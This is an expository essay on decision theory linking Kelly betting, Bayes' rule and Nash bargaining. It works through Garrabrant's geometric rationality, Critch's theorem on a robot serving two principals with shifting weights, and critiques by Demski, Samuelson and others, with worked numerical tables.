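The disagreement point is the easiest to vary. Here are the Nash bargains at the 95-cent odds, again with powers of 0.6 and 0.4, for three ideas of what happens if the selves fail to agree:

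| If the selves fail to agree | Stake on heads | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has any money | $17.89 | $117.00 | $82.11 |
| Each bets its own share with the bookmaker | $20.36 | $119.34 | $79.64 |
| The person keeps the 100 dollars and doesn't bet | $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

The second row fits the story about ownership most naturally, because each self could in fact bet its share alone. It gives a larger stake than Kelly's. In the last row the tails-self vetoes every bet on heads, however good the odds, because any such bet would leave it with less than 100 dollars. Only the first row is Kelly betting. Having no money is a natural zero for wealth, but nothing in the story says the selves would lose their money if they failed to agree.

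Setting bargaining powers equal to probabilities also needs a justification, because Nash's original solution gives all parties the same power. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on compromise between agents with different values, has an example with three players, two of whom want the same thing. If all three have equal power, each gets a third of the surplus, so the goal that two of them share gets two thirds. Equal power would be a poor rule for possible selves, because one can always divide an outcome more finely. One could split the tails-self into one who sees tails on a rainy day and another who sees it on a dry day, and together they would have twice the heads-self's power. If powers equal probabilities, the two would have, say, 0.2 each. Their factors in the Nash product combine into one with the original power of 0.4, so the bet stays the same however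 finely one divides the outcomes.

The assumption about identity matters most. In *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational*, Garrabrant describes an agent that takes an ordinary expected value over outcomes for each of several utility functions, then a geometric expectation across those functions. If the ordinary average covers the coin, A has one utility function and stakes all 100 dollars on heads, for an expected 120. Garrabrant moves the coin into the geometric expectation by giving the heads-self and the tails-self a utility function each. The ordinary average then covers only randomness in the person's own action, and a person who can stake any amount has no need to randomise.

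The Kelly bet therefore depends on treating two outcomes as two people, and on which outcomes one treats this way. A later reply, *Geometric rationality acts linearly in additive scenarios*, starts with two tosses of a fair coin. Before each toss, a person chooses between a ticket that pays two dollars for heads and one that pays one dollar for tails. Winnings from the first toss don't affect the second choice. There are four selves, one for each sequence of results, and each has a 25 percent chance of making both choices for all four.

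The self that will see heads and then tails would choose the matching tickets and win three dollars, but it wins nothing if the self that will see tails and then heads chooses instead. If each is equally likely to choose, it expects to win $1.50. Both do better if they agree to take the heads ticket both times, because each then wins two dollars whichever of them chooses. The self that will see two heads wants the same tickets, so three of the four selves now choose heads, all but the one that will see two tails.

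With more tosses, every self that will see heads more than a third of the time gains by joining this coalition. The binomial distribution puts these at 83 percent of the selves for ten tosses and 99 percent for fifty. In the limit, the person almost certainly takes the heads ticket every time, as anyone maximising expected money would. The reply concludes that the two approaches should give similar numbers in most realistic situations, and that people should judge them by a single bet with no bets after it. For that bet, we have only our intuitions about whether the tails-self has a claim.

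### One objective over pairs

The market of A and B had two subagents who each bet on two outcomes. Garrabrant's argument divides each of them again, into a heads-self and a tails-self. This gives four parties: A after heads, A after tails, B after heads and B after tails. We can put all four into a single bargain. Let w_i be subagent i's starting share of the money, p_i(x) the probability it gives to outcome x, and h_i(x) the money it will hold if x happens. The collective chooses the holdings that maximise

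sum over all pairs (i, x) of w_i × p_i(x) × log h_i(x)

subject to whatever bets are available. The claim that the three rules are one rule is at its strongest in this form, because all three can be read off the same line.

The sum is the logarithm of a Nash product. Each pair is a party with bargaining power w_i × p_i(x), and it gets no money if the parties fail to agree.

Bayes' rule comes from how the collective divides money within an outcome. Suppose it will have W dollars after heads. To maximise the sum, it must divide them in proportion to the subagents' powers, so subagent i gets a share of w_i p_i(heads) divided by the total of these terms for all subagents. If we read the starting shares w_i as prior probabilities, this share is the posterior probability. A and B have powers of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 after heads, so they divide the money six to one.

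Once that division is settled, the only remaining question is how much the collective should have after each outcome. Substituting the shares back into the sum leaves a constant plus

P(heads) × log W(heads) + P(tails) × log W(tails)

where P(heads) is 0.35, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. This is Kelly's objective for Marge. At a single set of prices it also gives each subagent the holding w × p / m that it would have got by Kelly betting on its own.

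The table gives the solution for A and B's 200 dollars under three betting arrangements.

| Party | Power | Bookmaker at even odds | No bookmaker | Bookmaker pays 95 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A after heads | 0.30 | $120.00 | $171.43 | $123.16 |
| B after heads | 0.05 | $20.00 | $28.57 | $20.53 |
| A after tails | 0.20 | $80.00 | $61.54 | $78.00 |
| B after tails | 0.45 | $180.00 | $138.46 | $175.50 |

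As before, the odds change the totals but not the ratio between A and B.

The results in the last column depend on A and B cooperating. If they went to the bookmaker separately, A would have 117 dollars after heads and B 20.53, a ratio of 5.7 to one, so money would no longer move exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Their combined bets would not match Marge's either, because they would pay the bookmaker's cut on both sides. Garrabrant suggests that they could bet with each other without the fee. If they do, and take only the remainder to the bookmaker, together they stake 56.32 dollars on tails there, as Marge would. So in a market with costs, compositionality holds only if the subagents trade internally.

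*Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) gives the general reason the two levels merge. If we take the geometric expectation over outcomes for each agent, and then the geometric expectation of those results over agents, the exponents multiply, leaving one geometric expectation over every possible version of every agent. The same proof works for ordinary averages, harmonic averages and a large family of others, so the merging is not specific to the logarithm.

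Of the geometric, harmonic and ordinary averages, however, only the geometric one gives the subagents shares of the money that match the Bayesian posterior. If the collective maximised a harmonic average of the holdings, with the same powers, A and B would divide the money after heads in the ratio of the square roots of their powers, and A would have 71 percent instead of 86. If it maximised the ordinary average, A would get all of it.

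Garrabrant also derives Bayes' rule without money, by treating each possible world as a party that wants as much probability as it can get and whose bargaining power is its prior probability. With no new evidence, the bargain leaves every probability unchanged. If the person then sees heads, the tails worlds must drop to zero. That makes the Nash product zero whatever the other worlds get, so the bargain can't rank the options. Garrabrant avoids this by requiring only that the heads worlds get at least some fraction b of the probability, and then letting b approach one.

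With b at 0.9, A's theory with heads gets 0.771, B's theory with heads gets 0.129, and the tails worlds share the remaining 0.1. As b rises to 1, the heads worlds stay in a ratio of six to one and approach 6/7 and 1/7. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* derives the same rule with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising under constraints. Garrabrant admits that this is a more complicated way to define something simple, but he values it because the same procedure can handle unusual kinds of evidence, such as learning that two things are independent.

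A Nash bargain also suits a collective with movable boundaries because, if what some parties get is fixed and the others renegotiate over the rest, they will choose the same division again. For example, if B's holdings stay fixed at even odds, A's two selves will still divide A's money into 120 dollars after heads and 80 after tails. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* recounts a proof by Lensberg that, when all parties count equally, only the Nash solution combines this property with Pareto optimality, indifference to the units of utility, and indifference to who is who. The property still holds when the parties have unequal powers, because fixing some factors of a product leaves the remaining factors to be maximised as before.

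But how members are grouped affects the result when the groups have something to fall back on. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* considers two societies that bargain with each other, each formed by a Nash bargain among its own members. A society's score is the product of its members' scores, and its gain from a deal is that score minus what it would have scored alone. Suppose one society has two members who would score 3 and 4 with a deal and 2 each without one. The society's gain is 3 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 8, while the product of its members' separate gains is (3 − 2) × (4 − 2) = 2. The bargain between societies therefore generally differs from one large bargain among all the members. When the disagreement point is having no money, the subtracted terms are zero and the two bargains are the same. Both the single objective over pairs and the 17.89-dollar stake depend on that disagreement point.

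StrivingForLegibility also notes that the merged objective is an expected logarithm, so a collective that follows it obeys the usual axioms of expected utility. In his wider theory, Garrabrant rejects one of these axioms, independence, which requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options never reverses the preference between them. The two theories give the same answer for A and B's bets because every uncertainty there is treated as uncertainty about identity. They can differ when each party also takes an ordinary average over chances of its own.

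### Utility that is already logarithmic

Many people get less satisfaction from each extra dollar as they grow richer, and a common model treats their utility as the logarithm of their wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility who maximises expected utility already places Kelly bets. What should they do if they also accept Garrabrant's argument?

The selves now bargain over utility instead of money, so maximising the Nash product means maximising the expected logarithm of utility. Because utility is itself the logarithm of wealth, the person maximises the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth. Garrabrant adds one dollar to wealth inside the inner logarithm, so that a self with no money has a utility of zero rather than minus infinity. For A, with 100 dollars at even odds, the best stake falls from 20 dollars to about 16.70.

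These bets no longer sum to Marge's. At even odds B would stake about 71.70 dollars on tails, so the pair's net bet would be 55 dollars on tails. Marge, with the same kind of utility, 200 dollars and the same average belief, would stake about 51 dollars, so an observer could now tell her from the pair. The shares of money in the pair would also not follow Bayes' rule, because that result depended on ordinary Kelly stakes.

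Garrabrant accepts this loss as a cost of the argument and doesn't commit himself. He thinks utilities are bounded, so nobody strictly has logarithmic utility, which is unbounded. He also points out that the usual argument from long-run growth doesn't support the double logarithm, since somebody who places enough bets will almost certainly end up wishing they had maximised the single logarithm. But his own argument is about fairness to one's possible selves in a single bet, and it does support the double logarithm for anyone whose satisfaction really is logarithmic. He isn't sure how a person could tell by introspection whether they have such preferences or only think so because they are used to betting by Kelly's rule.

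## Influence rather than money as what gets updated

The market of Kelly bettors and the bargain among possible selves both divide up money. Subagents can also share control over what the collective does, and that control can shift between them by Bayes' rule even if nobody owns or stakes anything. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved this for agreements that leave no room for further mutual gain, without using Kelly's rule or a logarithm.

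### Weights that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties with different goals and beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. Before they switch it on, they choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the machine might make. Each party judges policies by the utility it expects from them, given its own beliefs. The mathematics doesn't require a machine, so the two parties could also be subagents settling on a joint plan.

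Critch's theorem is that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always takes the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂]

P₁ is the probability that party 1 assigned in advance to the machine's observations, given the machine's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility that party 1 expects from the action under consideration, under its updated beliefs. The terms for party 2 are defined the same way.

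Bayes' rule uses the same product of a starting weight and the probability of what happened. If A and B start with equal weights and the coin lands heads, their weights become six to one, as their money did in the market. Here the ratio measures how much each subagent's wishes count.

If the two parties have the same beliefs, they always assign the same probability to what happens, so the weights never change. The theorem then reduces to an older result by John Harsanyi, that a group should maximise a fixed weighted sum of everybody's utility.

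### The coin that decides whose world is real

In the proof, the parties can choose between policies at random before they start, so any mixture of two available policies is also available. If we plot every policy as a point, with party 1's expected utility on the horizontal axis and party 2's on the vertical axis, the points therefore fill a convex polygon. Every point on its upper right boundary maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂.

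Critch then reads this sum as the expected utility of one imaginary agent. This agent believes that a hidden coin has landed on side 1 with probability w₁ or side 2 with probability w₂. If it landed on side 1, the world works as party 1 believes and only party 1's utility matters, and likewise for side 2 and party 2. The agent's expected utility is therefore w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], so a Pareto optimal policy for the two parties is an optimal policy for this agent.

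The agent can't see how the coin landed, but each observation is evidence about which party's world is real. The agent therefore multiplies its probability for each side of the coin by the probability that side's party gave to the observation. Its probability for side 1 always equals the weight it puts on party 1's wishes, because the same toss determined both whose world is real and whose wishes count.

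Nobody believes in this coin, which Critch calls a fiction. He admits that philosophers usually regard such a mixture of "is" and "ought" as an error, but he thinks it may describe a familiar experience. Many people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions. If a person contains several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, and acts roughly as the theorem requires, a shift in influence towards one outlook might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

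The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still does not want to change its mind. Critch calls this assumption critical, but he doubts how often people meet it. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI research, he said that whenever he has talked for long enough about a persistent disagreement, he has found some confusion or difference in information underneath it. Again, this difficulty does not arise for subagents with fixed theories, like A and B.

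### Dividing a cake by its colour

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10 percent chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the reverse. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) simplifies the story so that they disagree about the colour of the cake itself, which neither of them cares about.

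The robot could always split the cake, which would give Alice and Bob 20 each. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to splitting.

No robot with fixed weights can follow it. Whatever the cake's colour, such a robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives it all to Alice if her weight is above two thirds. Critch also checks the borderline weights, where the robot is indifferent between two options and could let the colour break the tie. In every case, at least one of Alice and Bob expects 20 or less.

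The policy is easy to produce if the weights can change. Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's scores are swapped and Bob gets it.

The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights, and different ones can lead to different policies:

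| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Bob | Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | Split | Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 18% to 82% | Alice | Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | Alice | Alice | 30 | 0 |

No starting weight makes the robot split the cake in both cases. The table also includes policies that few people would call fair. Critch points out that a machine that ignores one party completely is still Pareto optimal.

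The colour matters to the robot only because Alice and Bob disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on a piece of trivia. If two people bet 100 dollars on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, whoever holds the money needs to know the year, even if it affects nothing else the two of them do. Similarly, A and B's theories of a coin may have nothing to do with how they want to spend an evening, but if they had agreed on a Pareto optimal plan beforehand, the toss could still decide whose preference they follow.

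Critch doesn't recommend this arrangement. He told Filan that a Pareto optimal policy settles a small bet over control at every step, so a party with inaccurate beliefs keeps losing influence, even though it may have joined only because those beliefs made the deal look good. He described this as a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. Claiming every possible gain punishes people for having been wrong, but leaving some gains unclaimed makes it more likely that one party could do better alone and will walk away.

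### Why a selfish party might refuse the bet

Abram Demski observed that influence in Critch's theorem changes as wealth does in a market of Kelly bettors, so the parties can be described as Kelly betting with their influence. He was considering superrational agents, meaning agents who somehow settle on a Pareto optimal policy together.

But Demski had argued in *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* that the best reasons for Kelly betting depend on having logarithmic utility in what one stakes. Utility is rarely logarithmic in influence, and usually isn't even a smooth function of it. Once the robot has seen the cake, Alice gets nothing from any weight below one third, 20 from any weight between one third and two thirds, and 30 from any weight above that. Demski used the term "tipping points" for weights where a small change alters the decision. He expected a selfish party to care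 a great deal about bets that would move it across a tipping point and not at all about other bets.

This can be far from Kelly betting. For example, suppose Alice has 60 percent of the influence and Bob has 40 percent, and they trade claims on influence as A and B traded claims on dollars. The price of a claim on red is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

| Alice's bet | Her weight if red | Her weight if green | She gets | She expects |
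|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 93% | 14% | Whole cake or nothing | 27 |
| Smaller | 75% | 39% | Whole cake or half | 29 |

Alice has enough influence to make either bet at those odds. The smaller bet keeps her above a tipping point whether she wins or loses, so if she can choose freely, she has no reason to make the Kelly bet. If she had 50 percent of the influence, she would have a different reason to ignore Kelly's formula. Staking a tenth of the total influence would leave the cake split whether she won or lost, while any stake between a sixth and a half would give her 27. The Kelly stake, 40 percent of the total, falls within that range and does no better than the other stakes in it.

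Demski concluded that selfishness can't explain these bets and the parties must be making them for the common good. He found this very counterintuitive, since most people would assume that altruists have no reason to bet with each other. On his account, altruists bet because moving influence in exactly this way keeps the whole group Pareto optimal.

### An ordinary trade after all

Bunthut, a forum user, objected in *All of Bunthut's Comments + Replies* that ordinary selfish agreement is enough to explain the bets. The test was to vary how much Alice and Bob like half a cake. Each expects 27 from the bet on colour, so both would rather split the cake if half were worth more than 27 to each of them, and bet if it were worth less. The weighted sum also switches from betting to splitting at 27. After red, giving Alice the cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores whatever half a cake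 is worth to each of them, because their weights add up to one. So in this example the rule makes the parties bet exactly when both would choose to.

The objection also explains why Alice's smaller bet fails. Bob wouldn't agree to it, because it would leave him expecting 18 instead of 27. Alice seemed able to make it only because we let her buy influence at a posted price, when she needs Bob's consent to a policy for the cake.

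Bunthut added that a gambler who keeps some money after a lost bet can enjoy it, whereas the 10 percent of influence that Alice keeps after green gives her no cake. It reflects how badly she was willing to be treated in that case, and it is small because she thought green so unlikely. Many bets of influence therefore make no difference to what happens, and Bunthut pointed out that this does no harm. The theorem requires only that one can describe the parties' actions as following such weights, and other descriptions may fit equally well. For example, every starting weight between 18 and 82 percent describes the same division of the cake.

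Demski replied, "I think you are right, I was confused." He agreed that if a bet is a Pareto improvement, every party would selfishly consent to it, or at least wouldn't object.

The concession is correct, but the cake example is unusually tidy because Alice and Bob mirror each other. Suppose A and B are planning an evening. Each values its own plan at 30, a compromise at 20 and the other's plan at 0, and they agree in advance to let the coin influence the choice. If they start with equal weights, A's weight is 6/7 after heads, so they follow A's plan. After tails, B's weight is 9/13, just above the two thirds needed for B's plan to beat the compromise, so they follow B's plan. B gives tails a probability of 0.9 and expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A gives heads a probability of 0.6 and expects only 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is less than the 20 it would get by always compromising.

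This policy is Pareto optimal, but a selfish A would reject it if A could insist on the compromise instead. A different bet would suit both. After heads they follow A's plan, and after tails they toss a second, fair coin to choose between B's plan and the compromise. A then expects 22 and B expects 22.5. Critch's formula gives this policy if A starts with a weight of 9/17. Tails then lowers A's weight to one third, where the collective is indifferent between B's plan and the compromise, so the second coin can decide.

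| Policy | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always compromise | 20 | 20 |
| Equal starting weights | 18 | 27 |
| A starts at 9/17, second coin after tails | 22 | 22.5 |

Selfish consent therefore explains why the weights move by Bayes' rule once the parties have agreed on a Pareto optimal policy, but not why A would accept equal starting weights. Choosing those weights is a bargaining problem, which Critch lists among the questions his theorem leaves open. He notes that the choice must account for what each party could get without a deal, and that weights alone can't always determine a particular pair of expected utilities, which is why the last policy in the table needs a second coin. Consent in advance also doesn't guarantee that the loser will still consent after seeing the result.

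### A rate of exchange

Even when Demski thought of the bets as altruistic, he didn't conclude that altruists should place Kelly bets with their money. He compared weights to prices or exchange rates, and money to something people exchange. People don't give up influence to get something done the way they give up money.

Suppose the cake was red, so Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. The robot gives Alice the cake, and her weight stays at 0.9. If more cakes arrive, with no colour for them to disagree about, she gets those too. If she had bought the first cake with money, she would have had less to spend on the next, and Bob, with a tenth of the money, could eventually have bought one himself.

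Bob's weight of 0.1 means that the robot counts nine units of his utility as equal to one unit of Alice's. He gets no cake while they value cake equally. But if something comes up that he values more than nine times as much as she does, the robot will give it to him, and his weight will still be 0.1 afterwards. His weight also depends on the units of utility. If we doubled every figure on Bob's utility scale, we would have to halve his weight relative to Alice's to keep the robot's decisions the same. A subagent's share of the money doesn't change when we rescale its utility, so a weight and a wealth share can be equal only under a particular choice of units.

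The rate can become extreme. If A and B start with equal weights and their coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, A's weight becomes about 1,800 times B's. Under the policy they agreed on, B then gets its way only when it stands to gain more than about 1,800 times what A would lose, even on matters that have nothing to do with the coin.

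## The case that the three rules share only a logarithm

The single objective over pairs combines the Kelly, Bayes and Nash rules in one line with one logarithm. A sceptic can accept this algebra and still think the rules have little else in common, because each contains a logarithm for its own reason.

### Three reasons for a logarithm

The probability that a hypothesis about a coin gives to a series of tosses is the product of the probabilities it gives to each toss, so Bayes' rule multiplies them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but this is only a convenience, because multiplying directly gives the same posterior.

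Kelly's logarithm has two rival explanations. Kelly himself attributed it to the compounding of reinvested bets. The other explanation is that the logarithm describes how much the bettor values money.

Nash's logarithm comes from the fact that two people's satisfaction has no common unit. Using the product solved this problem in Bill and Jack's barter.

We can test how alike the rules are by multiplying one party's numbers by ten. For Nash, we can reuse the example of A and B's evening, with utilities of 30, 20 and 0, and assume both get 0 if they fail to agree.

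| What we multiply by ten | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utilities for the evening | Largest product | Compromise | Compromise |
| A's utilities for the evening | Largest sum | Compromise | A's plan |
| A's money if the coin lands heads | Kelly, at even odds | Stake $20 | Stake $20 |
| A's money if the coin lands heads | Largest expected square root of wealth, at even odds | Stake $38.46 | Stake $91.49 |
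| B's probability for heads | Bayes, after one heads | B's theory at 14% | B's theory at 62.5% |

In the evening example, the multiplication is only a change of units, so a sensible rule should ignore it. In the betting example it is a real event, as if somebody had promised to multiply A's money by ten if the coin lands heads. A Kelly bettor ignores the promise, but a bettor who maximises the expected square root of wealth does not. They differ because of their attitudes to risk, not because units are missing, since a dollar after heads is worth a dollar. Multiplying the 10 percent that B gives to heads by ten turns B into a different theory that is certain of heads, so the posterior ought to change.

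A defender of the single rule can answer that the test treats two different kinds of number as the same. In the objective over pairs, probabilities serve as bargaining powers, and multiplying one party's power by ten would change a Nash bargain too. This is a fair answer about the algebra, but a person updating on a coin toss has no utility scales to worry about, so Nash's reason for multiplying still doesn't apply to Bayes' rule.

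### Kelly as a taste for risk

SimonM, a forum user, began *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* by stating three times that Kelly is about repeated bets. Demski replied in *Kelly* is *(just) about logarithmic utility* that nearly every argument for the Kelly formula is either mistaken or assumes that the bettor's utility is logarithmic in money.

He starts with repeated bets. Someone who values money linearly, so that a second million is worth as much as the first, wants to maximize expected wealth. After two independent bets, that is their starting money times the expected return on each bet, so they maximize it by maximizing each return, which means staking everything both times. In an example from the comments, each bet has an 80 percent chance of doubling the stake. Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.6 a round, and the Kelly stake of 60 percent multiplies it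 by 1.36. After ten rounds, a bettor who started with 100 dollars has an expected 10,995 dollars by going all in and 2,165 by betting Kelly. The first figure accounts for the 89 percent chance that the all-in bettor is broke.

Most people find the all-in strategy reckless. Demski thinks they should conclude that they don't value money linearly, even when they face only one bet.

The usual derivation of Kelly's rule assumes that the share of wins will match the probability of winning, and Demski objects to this too. Suppose a bettor starts with $100 and stakes half their money on each of 100 tosses of a fair coin, getting back triple the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Their money doubles on heads and halves on tails, so 50 heads leave them with $100. By that standard the strategy is no better than not betting, and Kelly's formula recommends staking a quarter instead. But 51 heads would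 leave $400 and 49 would leave $25, and these results are nearly as likely as 50. The average of those two amounts is $212.50. The share of heads gets closer to one half as the tosses go on, but the number of heads doesn't get closer to half the number of tosses, and each extra head multiplies the final amount by four.

Demski had expected one argument for the logarithm to survive, which was that a long enough series of bets might push any sensible utility function towards it. Future bets can change what money is worth now. If all you want is a five-dollar bus fare, $2.50 is worthless to you, but it becomes worth half as much as five dollars when somebody offers you a fair double-or-nothing bet. He gave up this hope after reading a result by the economist Mossin, who showed that a whole family of utility functions, including the logarithm and the square root, keep their shape no matter how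 many bets are still to come.

Demski accepts one argument for Kelly betting that doesn't depend on logarithmic utility, which is that Kelly bettors tend to end up ahead of other bettors. That would matter to somebody who wants to be the richest person they know. He still thinks Kelly's formula is a decent rule of thumb for people, because human utility seems to be roughly logarithmic in money.

### What the long run proves

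The economist Paul Samuelson had made the central point decades earlier. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he conceded that somebody who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will almost surely end up richer than him if they both play long enough. He still declined to maximise it himself, because he was acting on his own tastes for risk.

His 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, gives the counterexample. If utility is a power of wealth, Kelly's strategy is never the best one for any number of bets, and it doesn't become a good approximation as the number grows. Here is what this means for A's coin at even odds, with a 60 percent chance of heads:

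| Utility of wealth w | Best stake on heads | Long-run growth per toss | Probability of heads at which a Kelly bettor would stake the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| √w | 38.5% | +0.1% | 69% |
| log w | 20% | +2.0% | 60% |
| −1/w | 10.1% | +1.5% | 55% |

After 1,000 tosses, the Kelly bettor has about a 99.9 percent chance of being richer than the square-root bettor. Yet the square-root bettor has no reason to switch. With 100 dollars and 100 tosses left, they value their own strategy the same as 5,050 dollars in hand, and Kelly's the same as 1,979 dollars. The ratio between these two values grows with the number of tosses.

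Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025; Larry Samuelson, not Paul) explain where the extra value comes from in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Over a long horizon, an investor whose utility is a power of wealth gets nearly all of their expected utility or disutility from sequences with one particular frequency of good and bad results. Only with logarithmic utility is this the frequency that will almost certainly occur. When the true probability of heads is 60 percent, the square-root bettor's expected utility comes mainly from sequences with 69 percent heads. These become vanishingly rare, but the bettor gets so rich in them that they outweigh the rest. For the −1/w bettor, who fears ruin, the frequency is 55 percent.

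Eden and colleagues also show that each of these investors holds the portfolio that the Kelly rule would recommend to someone with a distorted belief. In the market of subagents, suppose A had square-root utility and bet with the bookmaker at even odds. Its money relative to B's would then change in the same way that Bayes' rule changes confidence in a theory that gives heads a 69 percent chance, but A doesn't believe that theory. So wealth matches belief only if A is a Kelly bettor as well as an honest one.

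Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly's rule as a practical tool but concedes that it maximises expected utility only for logarithmic utility. He also reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each returning $1.14 per dollar on average. The 1,000 simulated Kelly bettors each started with $1,000, and their median final wealth was $17,269. Of these bettors, 166 finished with more than $100,000 and one finished with $18. Bettors who staked half as much had a lower median of $8,043, but 954 of them finished ahead, compared with 870 of the full Kelly bettors.

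Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz on Kelly's result that a gambler using his rule eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, which also holds for investment portfolios. Markowitz thought this justified saying that Kelly "does better" in the long run, but he added that it doesn't tell an investor with a finite life what to do. Ross (1999) objected more sharply that anyone who calls other strategies irrational is in effect calling every other utility function irrational.

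Some writers have tried to derive the Kelly rule without choosing a utility function. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, says that when Daniel Bernoulli adopted logarithmic utility, he unknowingly replaced an average over possible outcomes with a growth rate over time. Peters prefers the growth rate because he considers utility functions arbitrary enough to justify reckless behaviour. Demski replies that one could average many things over time, and that choosing the ratio of wealth between rounds amounts to choosing the logarithm.

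*A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly*, a reply to Demski, traces the disagreement to the order in which two limits are taken. It uses the coin that triples the stake and a bettor who values money linearly, and compares strategies by the total winnings of many copies of the bettor playing side by side. With a million copies and ten rounds, about 977 of the all-in bettors are still solvent, each with 59,049 times their starting money, and together they have more than a million Kelly bettors would. With a million copies and 100 rounds, almost certainly every all-in bettor is broke. Staking everything wins if the number of copies goes to infinity first, which corresponds to taking an expected value. Kelly wins if the number of rounds goes to infinity first, which is the order Kelly's derivation uses. Mathematics alone doesn't determine which order a person with one life and a finite number of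 bets should care about.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The sceptic's main argument about Nash's rule rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group has preferences between lotteries that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the group's preferences do too. Suppose also that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer and is indifferent when they all are. Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

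The proof uses lotteries. Since the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility for an option can depend only on the members' utilities. For each member and for the group, a fair coin toss between two options has an expected utility halfway between theirs. So if every member's utility for an option is halfway between their utilities for two others, the group's must be too, and the same holds for lotteries with other odds. A weighted sum, with or without an added constant, has this property, but a product doesn't.

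A and B's evening shows the difference. If the compromise isn't available, A's plan gives utilities of 30 and 0, and B's plan gives 0 and 30, so the product is zero either way. A fair toss between the plans gives each an expected utility of 15, and the product is 225. A group that maximised the product would therefore prefer the toss to either plan, like the couple in Garrabrant's example who would rather toss a coin between Atlanta and Boston than choose one.

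Such a group also violates the independence axiom. Suppose staying at home is worth 1 to each of them. The product is 1, so the group prefers staying at home to A's plan. A fair coin flip between home and B's plan gives expected utilities of 0.5 and 15.5, with a product of 7.75, while a flip between A's plan and B's plan still gives a product of 225. The group's preference has reversed, even though both options were mixed with B's plan in the same proportion.

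A weighted sum never reverses like this, but it also never ranks the toss above both plans. With equal weights, A's plan, B's plan and the toss all score the same, and with any other weights one of the plans scores highest.

The sceptic concludes that Nash's product describes a bargaining procedure. Two parties who want different things may settle on a fair coin toss, and the product is a good guide to which toss they should accept, but this doesn't mean that the pair has a joint preference for tossing coins. If A and B form one agent with preferences of its own, Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of those preferences, and it contains no logarithm.

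This argument is limited because Harsanyi assumed that everybody agrees on the probabilities, and A and B disagree about their coin. The theorem also doesn't justify its own assumptions. Someone who thinks the pair should prefer the toss can take the theorem as a reason to give up independence for groups. Or they can keep independence and say that getting B's plan after a fair toss is a different outcome from having it imposed, in which case the utilities above are incomplete.

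### Multiplying without the logarithm

Samuelson's criticism doesn't apply to Garrabrant's argument for Kelly betting, because a bargain among possible selves doesn't depend on repeated bets. Demski's criticism does apply, because anyone who makes that bargain over money will behave exactly like someone with logarithmic utility. The two explanations recommend different bets only for a person whose utility is already logarithmic. On Demski's account that person should still place the ordinary Kelly bet, while on Garrabrant's they should place a smaller one.

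Garrabrant also rejects the sceptic's description of what the rules share. He thinks the geometric expectation is the simple idea, and that people write it as an expected logarithm only because they are more used to adding than multiplying. On this view the rules share a way of averaging, and the logarithm is just notation. Nobody defines x × y by adding the logarithms of x and y and then exponentiating. The geometric expectation of A's wealth after a Kelly bet is an amount of money, $102.03, but it is hard to say what a logarithm of a dollar is.

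A simpler notation doesn't give a reason to multiply, however. The sceptic can restate the whole case without logarithms by saying that Bayes multiplies over observations, Kelly over rounds of betting, and Nash over people. Garrabrant admits that he has no unified theory, and he leaves open where the zero points of the utilities should come from.

In 2024 forum users discussed what would happen if people maximised the geometric expectation of utility in general. The rule has some appeal because an agent following it would refuse a 51 percent chance of creating a second populated Earth at a 49 percent risk of destroying this one, a gamble that an agent maximising expected utility may have to accept. But the rule also gives a value of zero to any gamble with even a one-in-a-million chance of zero utility, so it ranks a good gamble of that kind no higher than a terrible one.

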